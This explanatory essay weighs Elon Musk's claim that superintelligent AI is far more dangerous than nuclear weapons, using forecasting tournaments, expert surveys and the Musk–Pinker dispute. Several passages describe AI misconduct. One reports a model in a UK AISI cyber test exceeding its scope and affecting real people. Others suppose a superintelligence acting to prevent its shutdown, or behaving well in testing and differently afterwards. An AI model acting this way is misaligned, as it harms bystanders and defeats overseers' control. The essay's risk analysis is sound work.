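# Elon Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons

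## What Musk said at SXSW in 2018

On 11 March 2018 Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said that artificial intelligence (AI) is "far more dangerous than nukes". He was speaking at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly festival of technology, film and music in Austin, Texas. He meant what he calls "digital superintelligence", a kind of AI, not yet built, that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He wanted a public body to supervise AI developers, and he accused the experts who did not share his alarm of underestimating how fast the technology improves. He had made a milder version of the comparison in 2014, and he was still making it in 2023.

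Musk's standing on AI came from his access to the field, not from work as a researcher. He had helped launch OpenAI, an AI laboratory, in 2015, and told the Austin audience that he was "very close to the cutting edge".

### The session

Festival-goers heard about the event late the night before, according to Rawlins's *Musk says interplanetary colonisation vital* (2018). Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* estimated that about a thousand people still came, and their welcome for Musk reminded its reporter of a film premiere. The host was Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of *Westworld*, a television series in which people abuse conscious robots and later regret it. Audience members could submit questions through an online form and vote on other people's, which the Engadget reporter thought produced mostly soft questions.

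Most of the 80-minute session was about rockets, Mars and 2008, when SpaceX and Tesla both nearly failed. AI came up because an audience member asked why Musk's view of the danger differed so much from the experts'. Reporters' versions of his answer differ slightly in wording. The quotations here follow the fullest press report, MedCity News' *Elon Musk*, and the edited *Elon Musk transcript* (2018) published by Spaceship, an Australian investment firm, except where another reporter recorded a line that both left out.

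Musk began by criticizing AI experts, who he said "think they know more than they do". He said they define themselves by their intelligence and dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter than they are, so they discount it, which he called wishful thinking. This argument about motive is weak because a person can reject an idea out of vanity and still be right. His argument about the experts' record was better. Comic Sands, an entertainment site, quotes him as saying of the experts and the board game Go that "their batting average is quite weak", and Gonzalez, in *Elon Musk Stresses Out Over the Telsa Model 3 and A.I*, reports him saying that none of them foresaw such rapid improvement.

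Go is a strategy game that programs had long played badly. Musk said that AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, needed only six to nine months to go from losing to a reasonably good player to beating a whole group of players at once. Along the way, he said, it beat the European champion, then the longtime world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, then the reigning champion. A successor that learned only by playing against itself then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. "The rate of improvement is exponential," Musk said. Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and Musk did not say which quantity he meant. He supported the claim with these victories and a forecast that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle essentially all kinds of driving more safely than people do.

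Musk then turned to superintelligence. He said people have to find some way to make its arrival "symbiotic with humanity", and he called this "the single biggest existential crisis that we face and the most pressing one". An existential crisis, in this sense, threatens the survival of humanity or its civilisation. Musk also spoke in the same session about climate change and a possible third world war, and Greentech Media's *Elon Musk* noted that he ranked AI above both.

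Musk then said that he normally favours as little regulation as possible, but that AI poses "a very serious danger to the public", so a public body should have "insight and then oversight to confirm that everyone is developing AI safely". He went on to rank AI far above nuclear warheads as a danger, and added that no one proposes letting just anyone build a warhead. "Mark my words," he said, "AI is far more dangerous than nukes." Engadget also quoted him as adding, "Why do we have no regulatory oversight? It's insane."

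Musk made the famous claim as a step in an argument about regulation, though people usually quote it as a free-standing prediction. He argued that governments do not let just anyone make nuclear warheads, and that since AI is more dangerous than warheads, it makes no sense to let just anyone make AI.

### Which AI he meant

Musk limited his claim to superintelligence, a limit that much of the coverage left out. He excluded narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as driving a car or playing Go. Syrmopoulos, in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, quotes him as saying that narrow AI "is not a species-level risk". Musk said it would bring "dislocation", lost jobs and "better weaponry", but that digital superintelligence does threaten the species. Engadget reported the same distinction. Gonzalez adds that Musk said humanity must proceed carefully if it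 decides that superintelligence is the right course.

Musk's claim is that superintelligence would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons if somebody built it. The claim does not cover the AI of 2018. It also leaves out AI-guided weapons, because Musk counted better weaponry among the consequences that humanity would survive.

Musk had already drawn this limit before SXSW. About two weeks earlier, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had dismissed his warnings, and Musk complained on Twitter that Pinker had confused narrow AI, "eg. car", with general AI. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* (Morris, 2018) quotes Musk as writing that general AI has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function formally states what a system is trying to achieve, and an open-ended one has no point at which the system has achieved enough and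 stops.

He made a similar distinction at a closed meeting with US senators in September 2023. A person in the room told Fortune (2023) that Musk advised the senators to worry about "deeper AI" and not about self-driving cars. Fortune interpreted this as deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data. That reading is hard to believe, because self-driving cars also depend on deep learning. The contrast makes more sense if "deeper" meant more general.

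Little of this reached people who saw only the headlines. Lepitak (2018) wrote under the headline *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*. MedCity News and Syrmopoulos both used "AI is far more dangerous than nukes", though Syrmopoulos's article does include Musk's exclusion of narrow AI. The Irish Times reported that AI "poses a far greater threat than nuclear arms" and did not mention narrow AI. The MedCity News article did not mention it either, and Spaceship's editors cut the sentence about it from their transcript, so even a careful reader of the two fullest accounts could think that Musk's comparison included narrow AI, such as a Go program.

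Musk is partly to blame. His "mark my words" sentence has no qualifier, and he must have known people would repeat it. His argument also has a gap. Every example of progress he gave, the Go programs and the self-driving cars, was narrow AI, which he considered no threat to the species. To get from there to superintelligence, he needed a further premise, that fast progress on single tasks leads to general ability. Preliasco (2018) supplied one in *Our Last Innovation?*, an article for the festival's own magazine. If developers applied the same kind of machine learning to general problem-solving and got a system much better at it than people are, the argument goes, that system could then improve itself further in ways its makers had never imagined. This is a real argument, and an old one in the field, but the reports of the session do not show Musk making it.

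### From "potentially" to "far"

Musk had already compared AI with nuclear weapons nearly four years earlier. In early August 2014 he recommended a new book on Twitter, *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Pasick (2014) printed both tweets and explained the ideas behind them in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

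Bostrom starts from the premise that great intelligence need not bring humane values with it. He thinks a superintelligence that cares only about "calculating the decimals of pi" is possible, and probably technically easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. Such a machine would need matter and energy for its calculations, and people would be in the way, so it could harm them without hating them. Theorists in this tradition also expect an AI that can improve itself to pass human intelligence quickly, which would leave little time to correct a mistake. Musk's comparison makes little sense without this background, because a nuclear warhead, unlike the AI these theorists describe, has no aims and does not resist people who want to dismantle it.

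In October 2014 he returned to the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), again answering a question from the audience. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared AI's developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The rest of his answer got less attention. Live Science's *Elon Musk* reported him saying, more tentatively, that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at both the national and international level.

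Musk had mostly stopped hedging by July 2017, when he spoke to US state governors at their meeting in Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said robots would do everything better than people and then, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He also called it "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", which Morris (2017) quoted in his headline.

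Musk argued his case more fully in his speech to the governors than in the Austin session. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, bad drugs and bad food harm people but never put civilisation at risk, so governments could wait to regulate them until after the damage was done. With AI, he said, it is too late "by the time we are reactive". He also said companies would not slow down by themselves, because the shareholders of any firm that paused would ask why it was not developing AI faster when its competitors were. Only a regulator, he argued, could make all of them pause together.

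In 2017, Musk gave the example of an AI that was meant to raise the value of defence investments and might start a war through hacking, fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases. A system would not obviously need to be superintelligent to do that, so he distinguished less sharply between AI that threatens civilisation and AI that does not than he did eight months later.

Musk softened his demand a little in August 2017. On a call with Tesla's investors, he distinguished insight from oversight, saying the government should first find out what is going on and then decide which rules are appropriate (Fortune, 2017). In Austin, he shortened this proposal to "insight and then oversight."

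Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous" than nuclear weapons in a 2014 tweet, and "far more dangerous" at SXSW in 2018, with "by a lot" for emphasis. The later claim is much stronger. AI is potentially more dangerous if there is a real chance, even a small one, that it turns out worse than nuclear weapons. It is far more dangerous only if a catastrophe is likely, or would be so much worse than nuclear war that a modest chance of it is enough. Musk did not say which of these he believed or put a number on the risk. The main new evidence he offered was AlphaGo's string of wins since the tweet, which helps in estimating how soon superintelligence might arrive but not much in predicting what it would do.

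Musk was still making the stronger version of the claim in November 2023, when he called AI "more dangerous than nuclear bombs" at the New York Times DealBook Summit. Western Standard reported that he added, "You cannot just go make a nuclear bomb in your backyard." He was repeating his Austin argument, which used the bomb to show that dangerous things need rules. His position on who should enforce those rules has changed. In 2026, Fortune reported his proposal that rival laboratories review one another's models before release, with government as the last resort.

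### Four separate claims

Within a few minutes, Musk made three claims without separating them, though each could be true or false independently of the others. He had made a fourth in tweets the previous autumn.

1. Superintelligence is a greater danger than nuclear weapons.
2. Experts underrate how fast AI improves.
3. AI needs oversight by a public body, one with the power to inspect developers and to require safety.
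4. Competition between states for superiority in AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.

How dangerous AI is and how fast it advances are separate questions. Experts could be badly wrong about the speed of progress, and the resulting systems could still turn out to be manageable. Or superintelligence could be as dangerous as Musk fears but a century away, in which case the experts would be right to be calm about the near future. Faster progress makes the danger more urgent because it leaves less time to prepare, but it does not make the danger larger.

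The case for oversight depends on the nuclear comparison much less than the headlines imply. Musk argued for a public body because he saw AI as "a very serious danger to the public", a standard that many things far less dangerous than nuclear warheads also meet. The examples he gave the governors included cars, aircraft, drugs and food, all of which have regulators. Someone can therefore find the comparison absurd and still agree with him about the public body. Others may accept the comparison but oppose the body because they think it would not work or would hold back only careful developers.

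The claim about war is the most detached of the four. In a September 2017 tweet reproduced by Analytics India Magazine, Musk wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3." In Austin, he said that another world war would probably come at some point and might bring on a new dark age, but he was explaining why he wanted a settlement on Mars, and the reports do not show him blaming AI for the war. The claim in the tweet also doesn't require a superintelligence to exist, since two governments could go to war over AI because one believed, rightly or wrongly, that the other was about to pull ahead.

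## Whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

Musk never explained what he meant by "more dangerous". Risk analysts usually measure a danger by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, so a 1% chance of a billion deaths counts the same as ten million certain deaths. A technology can therefore be dangerous because harm is likely or because the harm would be enormous, and AI and nuclear weapons differ in both probability and size of harm.

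Musk's claim could mean at least three things: that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction this century, that it is more likely to cause a catastrophe this century (an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years), or that it can do more harm today. Musk was talking about superintelligence, so he can't have meant the third, but many people would take that meaning from the headlines.

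### What forecasters estimated in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the most useful source for the two readings about this century because its participants estimated both dangers under the same definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 were experts in various fields. The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

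Participants first made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. They could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts and scored higher for closer predictions.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and the Forecasting Research Institute, in its own account of the nuclear results, give these medians:

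| Outcome | Who estimated it | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
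| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 support Musk's ranking. Superforecasters and experts differed greatly about the size of the risks, but both groups' estimates for AI were about five times their estimates for nuclear weapons. The groups disagreed about which was more likely to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%. The ranking also depends on the period, since superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030.

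AI overtakes nuclear weapons in the extinction forecasts because forecasters expected an AI catastrophe to be much harder to survive. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. For the experts, the figures are 25% and 7%. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, but the gap between AI and nuclear weapons is wide.

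Multiplying probability by harm brings the two dangers closer together. This calculation assumes a world of eight billion people, in which extinction kills everyone and any lesser catastrophe kills exactly 10%, the minimum under the definition. The superforecasters' medians then imply (2.13% − 0.38%) × 0.8 billion + 0.38% × 8 billion, or about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100, compared with about 37 million from nuclear weapons. If the lesser catastrophes killed more than about 14% of people on average, nuclear weapons would cause more expected deaths than AI. So on the superforecasters' figures the two dangers are close, and "far more dangerous" is wrong. On the experts' figures, AI is worse however many people the lesser catastrophes kill. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent also makes AI worse, because extinction then outweighs everything else.

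These figures understate Musk's case in one respect, because he was talking about what superintelligence would do if somebody built it, while the forecasters had to allow for the chance that nobody does. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The 1% and 6% estimates are 14 and 11 times the nuclear ones, and of all the tournament's results they come nearest to supporting "far". The comparison is loose, since the survey question did not require AI to be the cause.

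Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to allocate an extra $10,000 or a hundred new researchers. But when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters gave the most to reducing the risk from nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the time but warranted less spending overall than nuclear risk did.

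These estimates date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the long-run questions, compared with about 30 AI experts, and the two groups rated different risks. Comparing their answers is a problem if people go into a field because its dangers worry them. Experts from outside the nuclear field put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear experts' estimate. The superforecasters' comparison avoids this problem because the same people rated both risks.

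Reciprocal scoring has its own weakness, since it rewards knowing what one's peers think. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.088%, but superforecasters are a fairly small social group and may simply know one another's opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Participants' later record on short-run questions does not help settle the disagreement either, because it did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

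### Ord's hundred to one

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates do match Musk's language. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. That is a ratio of 100 to 1, compared with the superforecasters' 5 to 1. Hadshar's statement that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks is therefore wrong for AI and nuclear war.

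Part of the gap comes from the definition. Ord was estimating the chance that something destroys humanity's long-term potential, an outcome that people could survive. A machine that ruled humanity forever would count under his definition, but not as extinction in the XPT. It is hard to think of a way for nuclear weapons to do that, so the broader definition raises the estimate for AI relative to the one for nuclear weapons. Ord also warned readers against taking his figures as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which he says their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

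Estimates of the risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude. Those that Hadshar lists beside the XPT's run from James Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120 to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's list for nuclear weapons runs from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. Some of the spread arises because the sources do not all define the outcome in the same way. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 and 1% for extinction from nuclear wars, again a ratio of five to one. Musk's ranking is therefore common among people who have tried to quantify the risks, but whether AI is "far" more dangerous depends mostly on which estimate for AI one accepts.

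### Why a superintelligence might be worse than a bomb

People decide whether to use a warhead and where to aim it. Making one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to produce. Enemies can deter a government that has warheads by threatening to strike its cities in return. None of this clearly applies to a superintelligence. It might have aims of its own. It would be software, which anyone who has it can copy easily, and if it existed in many copies, its enemies would have no single place to threaten.

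The XPT's teams gave several reasons why such a system might kill people. It might act first to stop them from shutting it down. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, it might use up resources that people need to live. Some teams added that an AI would have many means of killing people, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons themselves, and would need to succeed only once.

A nuclear war would fall mainly on the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would go looking for survivors on Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra afterward. A hostile superintelligence could keep hunting survivors. That would explain why forecasters thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to cause extinction, though some of them doubted that an AI would make the effort to find people in remote places.

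In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about this. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, and had them argue for eight weeks. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's went from 25% to 20%. (The outcome here included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.)

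Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals, which died out on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived.

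The mammal analogy shows that superior intelligence can be deadly without any hatred. It is weaker as a forecast because people design AI, whereas mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them. The danger then depends on how well people can control the aims of what they build. The sceptics also took this risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and the sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, compared with the worried group's 40%.

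### Warheads already exist

The most obvious objection to Musk's claim is that nuclear weapons already exist, and we can see how they could kill hundreds of millions of people without a theory of how future machines will behave. The superforecasters' median estimate for 2024 was 12,700 warheads in nine countries. The United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to a war that would have used far more.

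The probability of a nuclear catastrophe is harder to estimate, even with nearly 80 years of history. No nuclear war has killed 10% of humanity, so the observed rate is zero, and some XPT forecasters used the statistician's "rule of three" to set an upper limit. If something has not happened in n trials, the rule puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n per trial. After 77 years, that limit is about 4% a year. A rate that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 nearly certain, so the limit rules out very little. But forecasters can study past nuclear false alarms and crises, and they have nothing comparable for superintelligence.

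The greatest uncertainty about the harm is nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail far from the fighting, and in the more severe models billions of people starve. The models remain untested. Their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in which season, and researchers have to estimate how the soot would behave from volcanic eruptions. Some XPT forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter. Others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause one, and some suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had let their advocacy influence their models.

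The nuclear experts' estimate for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was seven times as high. The institute suggests that different views of nuclear winter may be the reason. Someone who trusts the nuclear experts about nuclear war (0.55%) and the superforecasters about AI (0.38%) would conclude that nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction, which is the opposite of Musk's ranking.

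The probability of an AI disaster is estimated from a chain of judgements about systems that do not exist. Hadshar reports the numbers that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave for the years to 2070. Carlsmith put a 65% chance on it becoming possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level. Given that, he put 80% on there being strong incentives to build them, 40% on safe ones being much harder to build than ones that look attractive but seek power in unintended ways, and 65% on some of these then seeking power with very damaging results. Multiplied together, these come to about 14%. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps, at 5%. The evidence is so thin that a reader could easily halve each of the four numbers, which would reduce the 14% to less than 1%. Careful people can therefore reach very different estimates,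 though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The argument with Steven Pinker

Pinker disputed the step in this argument about behaviour. In February 2018 he said on the podcast *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy* that fears of AI were as overblown as those about the Y2K bug, a date fault that people had expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000. If Musk were serious about the threat, he said, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars". NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* also quotes him calling Musk "the world's most energetic purveyor" of AI, and a hypocrite for warning about it. Morris reports that Pinker also said Musk does not fear that his cars will leave the road to run people over. Musk replied in a tweet on 27 February that cars are narrow AI, and that if "even Pinker" missed the difference, "humanity is in deep trouble".

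The reply mostly works as a defence against the charge of hypocrisy. A person can consistently build self-driving cars and fear a machine that outthinks humanity, just as a person can run a nuclear power station and fear nuclear weapons. Morris took Musk's side and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly", though he allowed that work on Tesla's driving software might contribute something to general AI. OpenAI would have been a better example for Pinker to use, because Musk had helped to found it and it was trying to build general AI, which is much harder to square with his warning. But even if Musk were a hypocrite, that would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

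Musk's reply does not address the stronger argument in Pinker's joke. Engineers take care that a self-driving car doesn't run people over on the way to its destination, and they would presumably take the same care with a more capable machine. Musk's tweet relied on general AI's greater computing power and open-ended goal. But we can't infer what goals a machine will have from its computing power, and Pinker disputed that engineers would build one with an open-ended goal. Musk needed to explain why methods that work for cars would fail for a superintelligence. Bostrom and others have tried to do so, for instance by arguing that a clever enough machine could behave well during testing and differently afterwards, but Musk did not use their arguments.

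Pinker later addressed the distinction in an interview that C C reposted in *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*, a thread on a science forum. He said general AI "does not exist at present, and is probably an incoherent concept". In his view, intelligence makes sense only relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. As an argument against the possibility of broadly capable AI, this is weaker now than when he made it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, had to consider both whether its models could automate AI research and whether they could help someone make biological weapons, a range that no car's software has. But Pinker is still right that a machine can be good at many things without wanting to take over.

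### The harm possible today

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The incident counts against Pinker's confidence that engineers will always get the limits right, but it was far less harmful than a nuclear explosion would be.

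Anthropic thinks the present danger is small but growing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In October METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

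By that verdict, nuclear weapons are currently more dangerous than AI, because they could kill hundreds of millions of people today. The verdict doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe, because a superintelligence by definition would not have limited capabilities. If current models were safe because their developers had learned to control their aims, one could hope that stronger models would be safe too, but safety that comes from limited capabilities declines as the technology improves.

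For that review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This bears on Musk's claim because the classic route to superintelligence involves machines that improve their successors.

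These assessments use words such as "low" where the XPT used percentages, so they can't be compared numerically with the nuclear figures. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the field is ready for more exact estimates. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for a period of months.

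## Whether experts underrate the pace of AI

In Austin, Musk said that AI experts expect AI to improve more slowly than it does. He explained this by saying that clever people dislike the idea of a machine smarter than they are, so they discount it. That explanation is relevant only if experts do underestimate the pace of AI.

Even if the experts were vain, they could still be right about the pace of AI. Musk also had a motive, because Tesla was selling cars in 2018 on the promise that they would soon drive themselves, and he gained if people expected fast progress. The only way to settle the factual claim is to compare dated forecasts with what happened. Few such forecasts had come due in 2018, but many have since.

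### The Go programs

Musk's main example was Go, and DeepMind's papers confirm the core of it. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result in the journal *Nature* in January 2016, calling it a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". That was a fair account of expert opinion: Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. (MedCity News dates the win over the top human player to January 2016, which is when the Fan Hui paper came out.)

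Musk said all these wins came within six to nine months, but the Fan Hui and Ke Jie matches were 19 months apart. He also said AlphaGo beat "everyone while playing simultaneously". He probably meant a game against five professionals who conferred and played as one team, held in the same week as the Ke Jie match.

He also seems to have treated two later programs as one. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned Go without any human games. Its neural network rated the possible moves in a position and estimated who would win. A search procedure used those ratings to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have alone. The program played itself this way, adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final results, and repeated the cycle. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero, from December 2017, applied a more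 general form of the method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games.

Musk said of AlphaZero that it "literally reads the rules" and can play any game. AlphaZero could not read. Programmers coded each game's rules into it and trained a separate network from scratch for each game. Its three games, chess, shogi and Go, are all two-player games in which both sides see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. Poker and most jobs don't meet those conditions. Experts did badly underestimate progress at Go, but Go is one game, and Musk picked it because they had been wrong about it.

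### What researchers predicted

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. The date had barely changed by the 2022 survey, which gave 2060, but it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, soon after ChatGPT came out. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar survey from 2019, which gave 2058 and also went back to some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so this group was becoming more sceptical shortly before the boom in language models.

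The researchers surveyed in 2023 evidently thought the 2022 forecasts were too slow, but their revision doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines able to do every occupation, though the first kind of machine could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that the surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field, but that bias would make the dates too early, so it can't explain forecasts that were too slow.

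In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

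### Forecasts that have come due

The XPT allows a fairer test, because its participants put probabilities on specific outcomes. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
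| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all four, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

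They expected much more progress on climate technology than occurred, so they were not gloomy about technology in general. Experts' median forecast, for instance, was that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual participants also did no better than two crude formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly.

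People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts. AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 forecasters for predictions about 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming benchmark (they forecast 88%, and the result was 80.9%) and too pessimistic about a hacking one (62%, and the result was 82%). They were most wrong about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised total of $16 billion by the end of the year, when it was actually $30.4 billion.

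In October 2026, Todd checked a wider range of forecasts against actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The result favors Todd's own view, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also includes his own errors. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

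### The length of tasks

When Musk called the rate of improvement exponential, nobody had a good general measure of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed one, the "time horizon". The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then found the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate as a doubling every seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

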